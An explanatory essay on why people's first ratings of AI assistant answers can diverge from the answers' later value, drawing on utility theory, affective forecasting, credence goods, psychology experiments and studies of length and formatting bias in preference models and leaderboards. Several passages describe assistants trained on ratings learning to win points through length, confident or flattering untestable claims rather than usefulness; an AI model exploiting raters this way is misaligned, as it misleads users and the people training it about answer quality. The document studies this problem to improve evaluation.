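# First-impression ratings and the experienced value of AI assistant answers

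## First ratings, later value and the prediction that connects them

People often rate the answers they get from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and the companies that build the assistants use those ratings to compare versions and train new ones. Most people rate an answer when they read it, before they have cooked the recipe, sent the letter or run the code. A *first rating* is a judgment made at that point. A *later rating* is the same person's judgment of the same answer after using it or learning more. An *outcome measure* is a result recorded without asking for an opinion of the answer, such as a test score, the time a task took or a score on a symptom scale. Later ratings and outcome measures together give an estimate of the answer's *experienced value*, which is what it turned out to be worth to the person.

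### A travel plan, from reading to use

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an imagined graduate student, Alice, who asks ChatGPT for affordable places to visit in the summer. ChatGPT suggests several cities. When the conversation ends, a small browser window prompts her to score the exchange on 5-point scales for qualities such as usefulness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness. At this point Alice has only read the reply and has not looked up a fare or a room.

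She then goes through several booking sites and pays for a trip. When the confirmation email arrives, a second window opens with questions about whether the conversation influenced her decision and whether she would now score it differently. By then she knows what things cost and what was still available. She does not yet know whether the city is pleasant in July, so even her revised scores come before she can judge most of what the advice was for.

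Gebreegziabher and colleagues also tested their software with real users, one of whom asked an assistant for an itinerary. He chose sights and hotels from it, rearranged the schedule and checked other services. He found the itinerary useful for narrowing his options but less dependable on hotel prices, which change from day to day. "I did act on it, mostly, like, not the entirety of it," he said. A single score for that itinerary has to combine the good list of sights with the poor guide to prices. He could partly judge the list by reading it, but he had to look up the prices.

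### How people rate answers, and what happens to the ratings

Ratings come in a few standard forms. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button records only approval or disapproval. On a scale, like Alice's, the rater gives a number. In a *pairwise comparison*, the rater picks the better of two answers shown side by side. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an early screen from the AI company Anthropic on which a paid rater talks with a model, chooses between two replies, and can add notes or an overall score. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tests a new model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

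*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports pairs of responses in which one scored higher but the other was chosen in a direct comparison. Annotators explaining their scores mostly gave reasons why each response was good, while those explaining a choice focused on differences, such as one response being "a bit unnatural" next to the other. The two methods agreed on a simple factual question with one right and one wrong response. A choice also omits how large the difference was, so narrow and overwhelming wins are recorded identically.

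To train an assistant on these choices, engineers first build a *preference model*, a program that takes a request and an answer and returns one number, r, meant to predict how highly people would rate the answer. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on the method, gives the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B: 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. The engineers adjust the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The assistant then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and a learning procedure makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI also used thumbs ratings from ChatGPT as an extra training signal. All of this can happen without anyone having acted on any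 of the answers, and training an assistant hard towards high scores may widen any existing gap between an answer's score and its value. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* describes human ratings as an indirect measure of the real target.

### Four kinds of utility

Economists have long used the word *utility* for what people get out of their choices, but the word covers several things that can differ. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish four of them in *Back to Bentham?*. *Decision utility* is the weight an option carries in a choice, which an observer infers from what people choose. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the chosen option is to live through, which is roughly what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. *Predicted utility* is how good or bad a person expects the experience to be, and *remembered utility* is how good or bad it seems to them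 afterwards.

The opening example involves a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference and uses either. The toasters have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility, and no record of his choices, however long, would reveal the difference.

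Kahneman and colleagues propose a way to measure experienced utility without inferring it from choices. They start from instant utility, the pleasure or displeasure of a single moment, which people can report as it happens. They then make three assumptions about how moments add up. Adding a neutral stretch of time to an episode leaves its total value unchanged, improving any moment never lowers the total, and replacing one part of an episode with a better part always raises it. They prove that, under these assumptions, total utility must rank episodes by the area under the curve of instant utility over time, after a suitable rescaling of the units. Duration therefore counts fully, and the date of the evaluation does not count. For a traveller, a few minutes of enjoyable reading would count for very little against a week of waking hours on the trip.

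A first rating can reflect more than one of the four kinds of utility. A pairwise comparison is a choice, so it reveals decision utility, the weight each answer carried when the rater picked. A score is closer to predicted utility, at least if the rater takes the question to mean "How well is this going to serve me?" But reading is also an experience, and a rater who enjoyed a lively answer may report that enjoyment on the same scale. In a later rating, the rater reports remembered utility, which is subject to errors of memory.

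Kahneman and colleagues limit their theory to cases where a separate value judgment has made experienced utility the relevant standard, and they do not think these cases cover everything people care about. The theory plausibly applies to a holiday, but mostly not to help with a tax return, where the point is to get the return right even if the work is dull.

They also describe how people asked to evaluate a lasting state often evaluate the change that leads to it instead. A buyer, for example, weighs the pleasure of getting a thing and neglects what it will be like to have it. This bears on first ratings because a person who rates a travel plan has just gone from having no plan to having one, and any relief they feel may be a poor guide to how the trip will go.

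### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own future feelings *affective forecasting*. Wilson and Gilbert's review *Affective Forecasting* (2005) reports that people are generally good at predicting whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. The most common mistake is the *impact bias*, an overestimate of both. In one study, college students predicted how happy they would be a year later if a random draw sent them to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the draw to matter a great deal, but a year later the students in the two kinds of dormitory were almost equally happy.

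One cause of the impact bias is *focalism*, the tendency to think about a future event and leave out everything else that will be going on. A football fan imagining the evening after a big win leaves out the deadline at work or the car that needs repair. People make more moderate forecasts when asked to think carefully about those other demands. A travel plan can lead to the same error because it lists sights and meals but not sore feet or a bad night's sleep.

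Another cause is that people do not foresee how much explaining an event to themselves will weaken their feelings about it. Wilson and Gilbert call this *immune neglect* when the event is bad. They describe an experiment in which people were turned down for a job they wanted. Ten minutes later, those rejected by a single capricious interviewer were less upset than those rejected by a whole panel, since one interviewer is easy to dismiss. People making forecasts did not anticipate the difference. The same process makes buyers happier with purchases they cannot return, although many pay extra for the right to return them.

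The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) divides the impact bias into an *intensity bias*, the expectation of stronger feelings than people go on to have, and a *durability bias*, the expectation that feelings will last longer than they do. It lists *projection bias*, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones, separately. For instance, shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. Similarly, someone who plans a trip while rested and fed will have trouble judging a schedule with four museums in a day.

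Psychologists have disagreed about the impact bias. Wilson and Gilbert criticized an article on forecasting by Levine, Lench and colleagues, who replied in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). The dormitory result is therefore better taken as an example of the error than as a guide to its usual size.

### When the quality of an answer shows

Economists have asked a related question about when buyers find out how good a product is. In *Advertising as Information*, Nelson restates a distinction he first drew in 1970. A buyer can determine a *search quality*, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before the purchase, but can determine an *experience quality*, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. The terms describe qualities rather than whole products, so one product can have both.

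Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the category now called *credence goods*. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain that the buyer of such a good does not know what he needs and may not find out even after using it. For example, a car owner can see whether his car runs again, but not whether a small adjustment would have worked as well as the new engine. Another of their examples is a taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city, who arrives but never learns whether the driver took the shortest route.

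AI answers have qualities of all these kinds, and it is more useful to sort the qualities than the answers.

| Kind of quality | In a travel plan | In other answers | When the user finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | It covers the right dates and is easy to follow | The letter is polite; the summary is short enough | On reading |
| Experience | The connections work; the days are not too tiring | The code runs; the soup tastes good | On use |
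| Credence | No cheaper route to the same trip existed | The code has no hidden security flaw; the medical advice was the best available | Seldom, unless an expert or a comparison reveals it |

How much a person knows about an answer when rating it depends on their effort and expertise. Alice can look up a museum's opening hours before she scores the plan. An experienced programmer can spot flaws by reading code that a beginner would discover only by using it, or never.

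Nelson's conclusion about sellers' incentives applies fairly well to AI assistants. A seller gains little from falsely advertising a search quality, because the customer notices before paying. With an experience quality, the customer's main defence is to refuse to buy the brand again. The maker of a stomach remedy will therefore call it the most soothing on the market whether or not it is, so the customer learns nothing from the claim. An assistant trained on first ratings is in a similar position, because it loses points for faults the reader can see and can gain them for pleasing claims the reader can't yet test. A later rating serves the same purpose as the customer's decision whether to buy again. Even later ratings fail for credence qualities, because a satisfied user, like the passenger in the taxi, still can't judge them.

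Some experimental evidence supports treating computer advice as a credence good. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, gave 1,263 people an estimation task with advice from an algorithm and found that participants could not verify the algorithm's quality. Explaining how it worked helped them notice its bias, but their decisions got worse. Showing them the correct answer after every round improved their decisions. The task was artificial and, unlike many requests to an assistant, had a known right answer, but the result suggests that users lack feedback on outcomes more than an understanding of how the algorithm works.

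### Three parts of the gap

A first rating can therefore differ from experienced value for different kinds of reasons. The reader may not yet be able to check some facts, she may misjudge her future feelings or needs, or she may enjoy reading the answer and let that raise her rating.

Some simple bookkeeping keeps these apart. Let F be the first rating and V the experienced value, on the same scale. Let P be how well the reader expects the answer to serve her, leaving aside how much she enjoyed reading it. Let Q be what she would expect if she knew every relevant fact about the world but knew herself no better than she does. Then

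F − V = (F − P) + (P − Q) + (Q − V).

The first bracket is liking for the text, the second is the effect of unchecked facts, and the third is the user's misjudgment of her own needs. Suppose Alice rates a travel plan 4.5. She expects using it to be worth only 4.2, and the other 0.3 comes from the charm of the writing. Had she known that the best museum was closed for repairs, she would have expected 3.4. The trip turns out to be worth 3.0 to her, because she wanted more rest than she had thought. The total gap of 1.5 therefore consists of 0.3 for the reading, 0.8 for the facts and 0.4 for the misjudged need. The brackets can also have opposite signs. A plain list of trains and hostels may lose half a point because it is dull and gain half a point because the traveller overestimates how much she will like hostels. The two errors then cancel, and the first rating matches the experienced value.

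*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most formal treatment of the part that concerns facts. It models a person who talks with an AI system and then acts. Her utility is U = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward her situation and actions bring her at each later time t, and γ discounts more distant rewards. The *foresight value* is the expected U under the beliefs she holds when the conversation ends. The *hindsight value* is the expected U under a separate model of the world, which can be kept independent of what the system told her. An on-the-spot rating follows foresight value, which depends on beliefs the answer helped to form. For example, a rosy description of a hotel raises foresight value without improving the hotel. Both definitions use the same preferences, so the difference between the two values comes from beliefs about the world. The theory therefore does not cover a person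 who misjudges her own tastes.

Forecasting research studies how well people predict their own feelings, but the worth of an answer is often practical, such as catching a train or having a tax form accepted. Liang and colleagues score purchases in a simulated shop without reference to feelings. A product that fails the customer's requirement scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and a suitable product scores the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price paid. A customer who pays 400 when 300 would have been enough therefore scores 0.75. She may have predicted her feelings about the product perfectly but not known about the cheaper one. Of the three parts, only misprediction of oneself is strictly a forecasting error, so the impact bias does not explain why a reader believes a hotel that closed last year is still open.

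Liking for the text is harder to isolate, because a pleasant text may also be useful. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares answers while controlling for the request, the model and the position on the screen. Of the features examined, length was most strongly associated with people's ratings, at 5.56 points for each standard deviation of extra length, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. Some of those points may be for the look of a longer answer and some for the additional help it contains, but the association can't separate the two.

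For some requests, people use the answer just by reading it. Lambert begins his chapter with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different assistant, and asks which is better. A reader who wanted a poem to enjoy has had most of its value by the time she finishes it, so her first rating is already close to a report of experienced utility and involves little prediction.

### How far apart: shift, correlation and reversal

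We can measure how far first ratings depart from later value in more than one way, and those measures can give completely different results. Suppose a person gives five answers first scores of 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3, uses them all, and then scores them again. The table shows three possible sets of later scores, which stand in for experienced value.

| Answer | First score | Later scores, case 1 | Later scores, case 2 | Later scores, case 3 |
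|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| **Mean** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Correlation with first score** | | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |
| **Pairs reversed, out of 10** | | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The *mean shift* is the change in the average. The *correlation* measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, from +1 for perfect agreement to −1 for perfect opposition. Five answers make ten pairs, and a *reversal* is a pair whose order by first rating is the opposite of its order by experienced value.

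In case 1, the later value of every answer is one point below its first rating, but no pair reverses. In case 2, the average stays the same, but all ten pairs reverse. Case 2 is worse for a person who has to pick one answer, even though its average holds up better. She picks answer A, which has the highest first rating. A is still the best of the five in case 1 but the worst in case 2, where she gets 3 when she could have had 5. A random pick would have given her 4 on average. In case 3, the correlation is high and only two pairs reverse, but one of the reversals is at the top, so her pick is worth half a point less than the best answer. If only C and D had reversed, she would have picked the best answer.

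Training on pairwise comparisons is also sensitive to reversals, because they mark the wrong answer as the better one. A disappointment that lowers every answer equally has no effect on what the model learns, since the formula for the preference model contains only the difference r_A − r_B, and subtracting one point from both numbers leaves it unchanged. The mean shift matters for other purposes, such as reporting how satisfied a company's users are or deciding whether to ask an assistant at all or buy a guidebook.

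Overestimating how strongly one will feel is the best-known forecasting error, but it may not be the most damaging one here. People who overestimate every feeling in the same proportion exaggerate the differences between options but still rank them correctly. In the dormitory study, the difference students expected almost disappeared, so a student who chose by forecast would have gained or lost very little. Rankings reverse when errors affect some options more than others, for example when one plan includes a museum that has closed and its rival does not, or when one plan is much better written than the other.

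First ratings can also overstate the value of one assistant's answers more than another's, which can reverse their ranking. Suppose assistant A's answers average 4.4 on first rating and 3.5 after use, while assistant B's average 4.1 and 3.9. A company that chose between them on first ratings would keep A, even though B's answers were rated higher after use.

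## Psychology experiments that compare choosing with using

Researchers in marketing and psychology were looking for reversals between first and later judgments well before AI assistants existed. In their experiments, people judge a product, a task or a piece of advice and then use it or live with it. Most of the items are small, such as posters and chocolates, but random assignment often lets researchers tell why the first and later judgments differ.

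### Products with many features

*Feature Fatigue* (Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, 2005) reports three studies of how people evaluate products before and after using them. Before use, people gave more weight to capability (what a product can do) and less to usability (how easy it is to operate) than they did afterwards. As a result, they tended to choose products that were too complex to give them the most satisfaction. In an example from MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*, participants at first leaned towards a digital video player with 21 features over one with seven.

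Buyers can change which of two products they prefer without learning anything new about either, because they change how much weight they give each quality. Suppose a complex player rates 9 out of 10 for capability and 4 for usability, while a simple one rates 6 and 8. A buyer who gives capability 70% of the weight and usability 30% scores the complex player 7.5 and the simple one 6.6. If, after a month of use, the same buyer gives capability 40% and usability 60%, the scores become 6.0 for the complex player and 7.2 for the simple one.

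Thompson and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the seller's decision. In the model, the number of features that attracts the most first-time buyers is too high and can reduce a customer's long-term value to the company. The more a company cares about future sales, the fewer features it should include. A developer who tunes an assistant only to first-impression ratings resembles a company that designs its product only to maximize first purchases.

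The parallel is weaker for short tasks. The owner of a video player has to deal with its menus every time she uses it, for months, whereas many AI answers are used once, within minutes. Someone who wants a single spreadsheet formula can copy it and ignore the five alternatives below it, and by the time she gives her first rating, she has already spent the extra time reading. Feature fatigue seems more likely with answers that people reuse, such as a twelve-week training plan or a budgeting template with forty categories.

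The Smith School of Business (2006) reports that Rust advises shoppers to try out a product and compare several before buying. Trying a product gives the buyer some of the knowledge that comes with use, but comparing several can introduce a different error.

### Comparing two options and living with one

People often choose by comparing options but then experience only the one they chose. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, call the first situation *joint evaluation* and the second *single evaluation*. Even small differences are easy to see in joint evaluation, but in single evaluation people can usually tell whether something is good or bad without knowing exactly how good or bad. People comparing options therefore tend to overestimate how much a difference of degree, such as a slightly larger house, will matter once they have nothing to compare it with. A difference between good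 and bad, such as between an interesting job and a tedious one, is noticeable in both situations.

In the first experiment, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems. One group compared four possible sales figures and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy each would make them. Each of the other four groups considered only one figure.

| Copies sold | Happiness, comparing all four figures | Happiness, seeing one figure |
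|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures expected selling 240 copies to make them 5.2 points happier than selling 80. Between the groups that each saw only one figure, the difference was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. But the students who compared the figures underestimated the difference between selling no copies and selling 80.

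The students in the first experiment only imagined the sales, so Hsee and Zhang ran a second experiment with a real task. Some of its 360 students read a list of 10 or 25 pleasant words, such as "love", or 10 or 25 unpleasant ones, and reported how they felt. Others compared all four tasks and predicted how each would make them feel. They expected the longer pleasant list to make them 0.7 points happier than the shorter one, but the students who read the longer list were no happier. Their prediction for the difference between ten pleasant and ten unpleasant words was nearly exact, at 2.03 points against an actual 2.07. A third group made predictions about one list without seeing the others, and their answers resembled those of the students who did the reading, so the error came from comparing the lists and not from having to predict.

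In the third experiment, people had to trade one advantage against another, and most chose the combination that turned out to be less enjoyable. The participants, 243 students in eastern China, could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate, whether for themselves or for someone else. Other students received one combination without knowing about the other. On a scale from −4 to +4, those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41 and those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71. Students who chose for others had expected the larger chocolate to be worth 2.2 points more than the smaller one, but the size made no reliable difference to the people who ate the chocolate.

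In 2021, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of these experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. The poem book results replicated, but *Distinction Bias*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records the overall outcome as mixed. Nobody in the poem book experiment experienced the outcomes, so its replication supports the claim about comparison more than the claim about use.

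Pairwise comparison of AI answers is a form of joint evaluation, whereas a user ordinarily gets a single answer. A rater may choose a travel plan because it lists ten museums and the other lists seven. A traveller who had only the shorter plan would probably never miss the other three museums, but she would notice if the plan's days were too tiring, with or without a comparison. Rating each answer alone would reduce the effect of small differences but also make it harder to say how good an answer is.

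Hsee and Zhang recommend comparing options for some purposes. They advise buyers to compare when people will also make comparisons during use, as with a dress for a party where guests will look at each other's clothes. They also think an admissions officer should compare applicants, because the aim is to find academic potential, not to enjoy an experience. Many requests to an assistant are more like the admissions officer's task. A rater who sees two conflicting explanations of a tax rule may notice an error that she would have missed in either one alone. A difference between answers can also have practical value without affecting anyone's happiness, as when a traveller saves forty minutes by taking the shorter of two routes but never hears of the longer one.

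### Giving reasons before choosing

Some rating systems ask people to explain their judgments, and explaining a preference can change it. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed five posters to 43 female students. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and, as an unexpected gift, picked one to take home while nobody was watching.

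Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About 25 days later, a researcher reached 40 of the students by telephone and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. On a scale combining their answers, where zero is about average, those who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26. Before choosing, however, the students who gave reasons had rated the posters they went on to take slightly higher than the other students had rated theirs.

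Wilson and colleagues think that some qualities are easier to put into words than others. The students gave roughly two reasons for liking each humorous poster and one for disliking it, although such posters had been unpopular in earlier tests. Their ratings then matched their written reasons very closely. At home they presumably stopped thinking about the reasons, and their usual taste returned. The lower satisfaction is better established than this explanation. Only six of the students reached by telephone had both given reasons and taken a humorous poster. These six were the least satisfied, but they had chosen the posters themselves.

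The students' own later opinions were a better test than expert opinion. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, giving reasons had moved people's ratings of strawberry jams away from those of experts, but as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge, disagreeing with experts about jam is not necessarily a mistake.

The risk of asking raters for reasons probably depends on what makes an AI answer good. A rater can easily write that a letter of condolence is detailed and well organized, but may find it harder to explain why a shorter one sounds more sincere. Asking for reasons could then favour the detailed letter. Wilson and colleagues expect little harm with something like a can opener, because the reasons people can state are mostly the real ones. A short piece of code that either runs or fails is more like the can opener. Expertise may also reduce the risk. The drop in satisfaction was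 largest among students with little education in art and slight among the others, though the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

### How the question affects the forecasting error

The dispute over the impact bias is partly about what researchers ask. In the usual procedure, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. After the event, they report how happy they feel in general. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that people who have just imagined an election result take the first question to be about that result. When the later question does not mention the election, they report on their lives as a whole. The two answers can therefore differ even if the prediction was right.

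In one study, 394 students predicted three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election how happy they would feel if Barack Obama won. Half were asked about their happiness in general and half about their happiness with the result, but the wording made almost no difference to the predictions. Among Obama's supporters, the averages were 7.43 and 7.50 out of 9. One to three days after the election, the students again answered one of the two questions. Those asked about their general happiness appeared to have overestimated the effect of the result, whichever candidate they supported. Among those asked about the result, supporters of the losing candidate, John McCain, had predicted their feelings accurately, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 for the question about the result and 0.30 for the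 general one.

An experiment on exam grades showed that much but not all of the error came from students misunderstanding the question about their general happiness. Students who received a lower grade than expected had underestimated their later general happiness by 1.94 points on a 9-point scale. Levine and colleagues first asked another group how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. This clarified the general question, and the average error fell to 0.63 points.

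Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. When people were asked after a delay how they felt in general, they had overestimated their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect. When they were asked immediately how they felt about the event, the average error was close to zero. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others, miscoded some, and merged conditions designed to produce opposite effects.

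The corrections matter most for questions about the event itself. Levine and colleagues report that Wilson and Gilbert's recalculation raised the error for these questions from about zero to 0.50 when they were asked immediately (0.35 without the most disputed studies), and from 0.37 to 0.53 when they were asked after a delay. Each figure comes from only about seven studies. General questions asked after a delay still gave a larger error than the other kinds of question combined. It is therefore unsettled whether people overestimate their feelings about a particular event slightly or moderately, but the wording of the later question does affect the result.

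When people report their feelings also matters, even over a couple of minutes. In another experiment by Levine and colleagues, people who had seen only a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death predicted that reading the full article would make them feel bad at an average level of 4.92 out of 9. Those who read it and reported their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not reliably different. Those who watched a neutral two-minute video between reading and reporting averaged 2.93.

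To compare first and later ratings of an AI answer fairly, researchers should therefore ask the same question about the same answer both times. Suppose someone rates a comforting reply highly and fills in a general mood questionnaire a week later. An average mood score would not show that she had overrated the reply, because her job, her sleep and the weather also affect her mood. Researchers could still use the score to check whether the reply had a lasting effect by comparing her with similar people who had not received it.

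### When more advice seems like better advice

Written advice resembles an AI answer more than a poster or a chocolate does. *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) reports experiments with 8,693 adults on whether the best performers give the best advice. The main task was Word Scramble, a game in which players have 60 seconds to find as many English words as they can in a 4×4 grid of letters. Each word must follow a path of neighbouring tiles and can use each tile only once.

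In the first experiment, more than 1,100 participants played three rounds and then said whose advice they wanted. They strongly preferred advice from the best performers.

In the second experiment, 100 people played six rounds, wrote advice for future players and rated its quality. The best performers thought they had given the best advice. The researchers then recruited 2,085 new players and randomly assigned them to play with or without advice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice—They Just Give More*, players in the advice group completed one round, read a randomly chosen adviser's advice and played five more. Their scores improved after they read the advice and tended to keep improving. However, the best performers' advice helped no more, on average, than anyone else's. A similar experiment with darts gave similar results.

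The players nevertheless thought the best performers' advice had helped them more. They knew nothing about how well their advisers had played, so something in the text of the advice must have given them that impression.

Two research assistants who did not know the purpose of the research coded the advice for seven properties, including how authoritative, articulate, obvious and easy to act on it was, and how many suggestions it contained. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted both how helpful players found the advice and how much they thought it had improved their play. That number did not correlate with how well the advice worked. The best performers had written more suggestions. This evidence is correlational, so advice with many suggestions may also have differed in some way that the research assistants did not code. They also counted suggestions rather than words, so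 a long answer explaining one idea would have had a lower count than a short list of ten.

What this experiment implies about the value of later ratings depends heavily on whether players judged the advice before or after using it. The wording of the published accounts suggests they judged it afterwards, although the accounts do not give the exact order of the steps. Levari and colleagues write that participants believed the advice "had been" more beneficial, and Levari told the Association for Psychological Science that people "thought that it helped them more". If players did judge the advice after using it, five rounds of play did not remove the false impression. Playing may still have weakened it, but these accounts describe no earlier rating for comparison.

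Using the advice might not correct the judgment, because practice alone also raises scores. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, notes that the people who wrote the advice had themselves improved over their six rounds. A player who does better after reading eight suggestions seems to have good evidence that they worked, but she cannot see how she would have done with two or none. How much the advice contributed is therefore a credence quality, one that people cannot readily judge even after use. The awkwardness of a video player's menu is an experience quality, so using the player can correct a first impression of it.

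People who later rate an AI answer highly may therefore be repeating the mistake in their first rating. A candidate who follows an assistant's ten tips for a job interview and gets the job may sincerely report that the tips were useful, even if she would have been hired anyway. Levari's team could detect the error, which asking the same players again would not have revealed, because they recorded game scores and had assigned advisers to players at random.

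Extra suggestions may still be useful in other situations. Young points out that players might have benefited from more of them if they had had more time to absorb and apply them. A player may be able to follow only one suggestion in a 60-second round, but a person with a dripping tap can try several repairs in turn, and the fifth may be the one that works. The game also tested advice on how to do something, whereas people often ask what to do. An expert who cannot teach a skill may still know which option to pick.

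On average, the longer advice did no harm either. It was as effective as the shorter advice, so preferring it is not a reversal in the strict sense. The preference could still affect the training of an assistant. If raters repeatedly choose the answer with more suggestions when both would work equally well, a preference model will learn to reward suggestions that add nothing.

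## Experiments on length and confidence

Players of the word game liked advice with more suggestions, although it helped them no more than shorter advice. People who rate AI answers similarly prefer long answers and answers that sound confident. These preferences are not necessarily mistaken, since a longer answer may contain a step that the reader needs, and a confident one may be right.

### How strongly length moves ratings

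In *A Long Way to Go*, an early study of assistant training, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions, votes on a technical question-and-answer site, and machine-made preferences between replies in a conversation. In all three cases, the models learned to write more. On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words).

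The preference model's scores also rose. To measure how much of the rise came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens, and compared scores before and after training within each group. If the models had learned to write better answers, scores should have risen among answers of similar length. On the general questions, only 2% of the gain remained when answers of similar length were compared. The figure was 27% for the conversations and 53% for the technical questions, where answers had little room to grow because they were already near the length limit.

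They then discarded the preference model and rewarded the language model only for coming close to a target length. The resulting model beat the original in 56% of comparisons on the general questions, against 58% for ordinary training, and in 64% on the conversations, against 63%. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may have been biased towards length themselves. But longer answers did not always win. When the researchers had the original model write eight answers and kept the longest, it won only 48% of comparisons on the general questions, even though these answers were longer than those of the model trained for length. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides the word count, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

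AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model compares an assistant's answers with a reference model's, had a similar weakness. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) showed that one model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to answer briefly or at length. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

People also tend to prefer longer replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally shows users two replies side by side, one from the model they have been talking to and one from a rival. Users can prefer either reply, or call both good or both bad. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and a reply 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. A difference of 2,000 tokens is around 1,500 words, and most pairs are much closer in length.

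Users also preferred replies with richer formatting and, more surprisingly, replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users took the wait as a sign of deeper thinking, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. If the explanation is right, slow loading raises first ratings but slightly lowers experienced value, since users gain nothing from the wait itself.

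### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous assistants. Its leaderboard ranks the assistants by the results. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group then running the site, explains how it separated the effect of style from other influences on the results.

The ordinary ranking uses the same formula as a preference model and is fitted to the votes in the same way, but it gives one number, β, to each assistant instead of one to each answer.

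To adjust for length, LMSYS first calculates the difference between two answers as a share of their combined length, (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B). For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, this is 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33, although the difference is again 20 tokens. LMSYS rescales these values so that different features are comparable, and does the same for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It then adds the results to the formula:

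P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Each z is the rescaled difference in one feature, and each γ is that feature's weight in people's votes. A computer estimates every β and γ together, and the leaderboard ranks assistants by β alone. The computer can separate β from γ because the same assistants are compared many times with answers of varying length. If A does better against B when A's answer is longer, the estimated weight on length goes up.

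LMSYS reported these weights in August 2024:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Length had by far the largest weight. Lists seem to matter a good deal when the formula omits length, but their weight falls by almost three quarters when length is included. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the weight first given to lists was due to length.

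If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual, a weight of 0.249 means that the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 56% of the time when they differ by one unit in length. Suppose that A beats B in 60% of votes and that A's answers are always one unit longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to a total of 0.405 in the exponent. Length accounts for 0.249 of that, leaving 0.156 for the assistant itself, so A would be expected to win about 54% of the time with answers of equal length.

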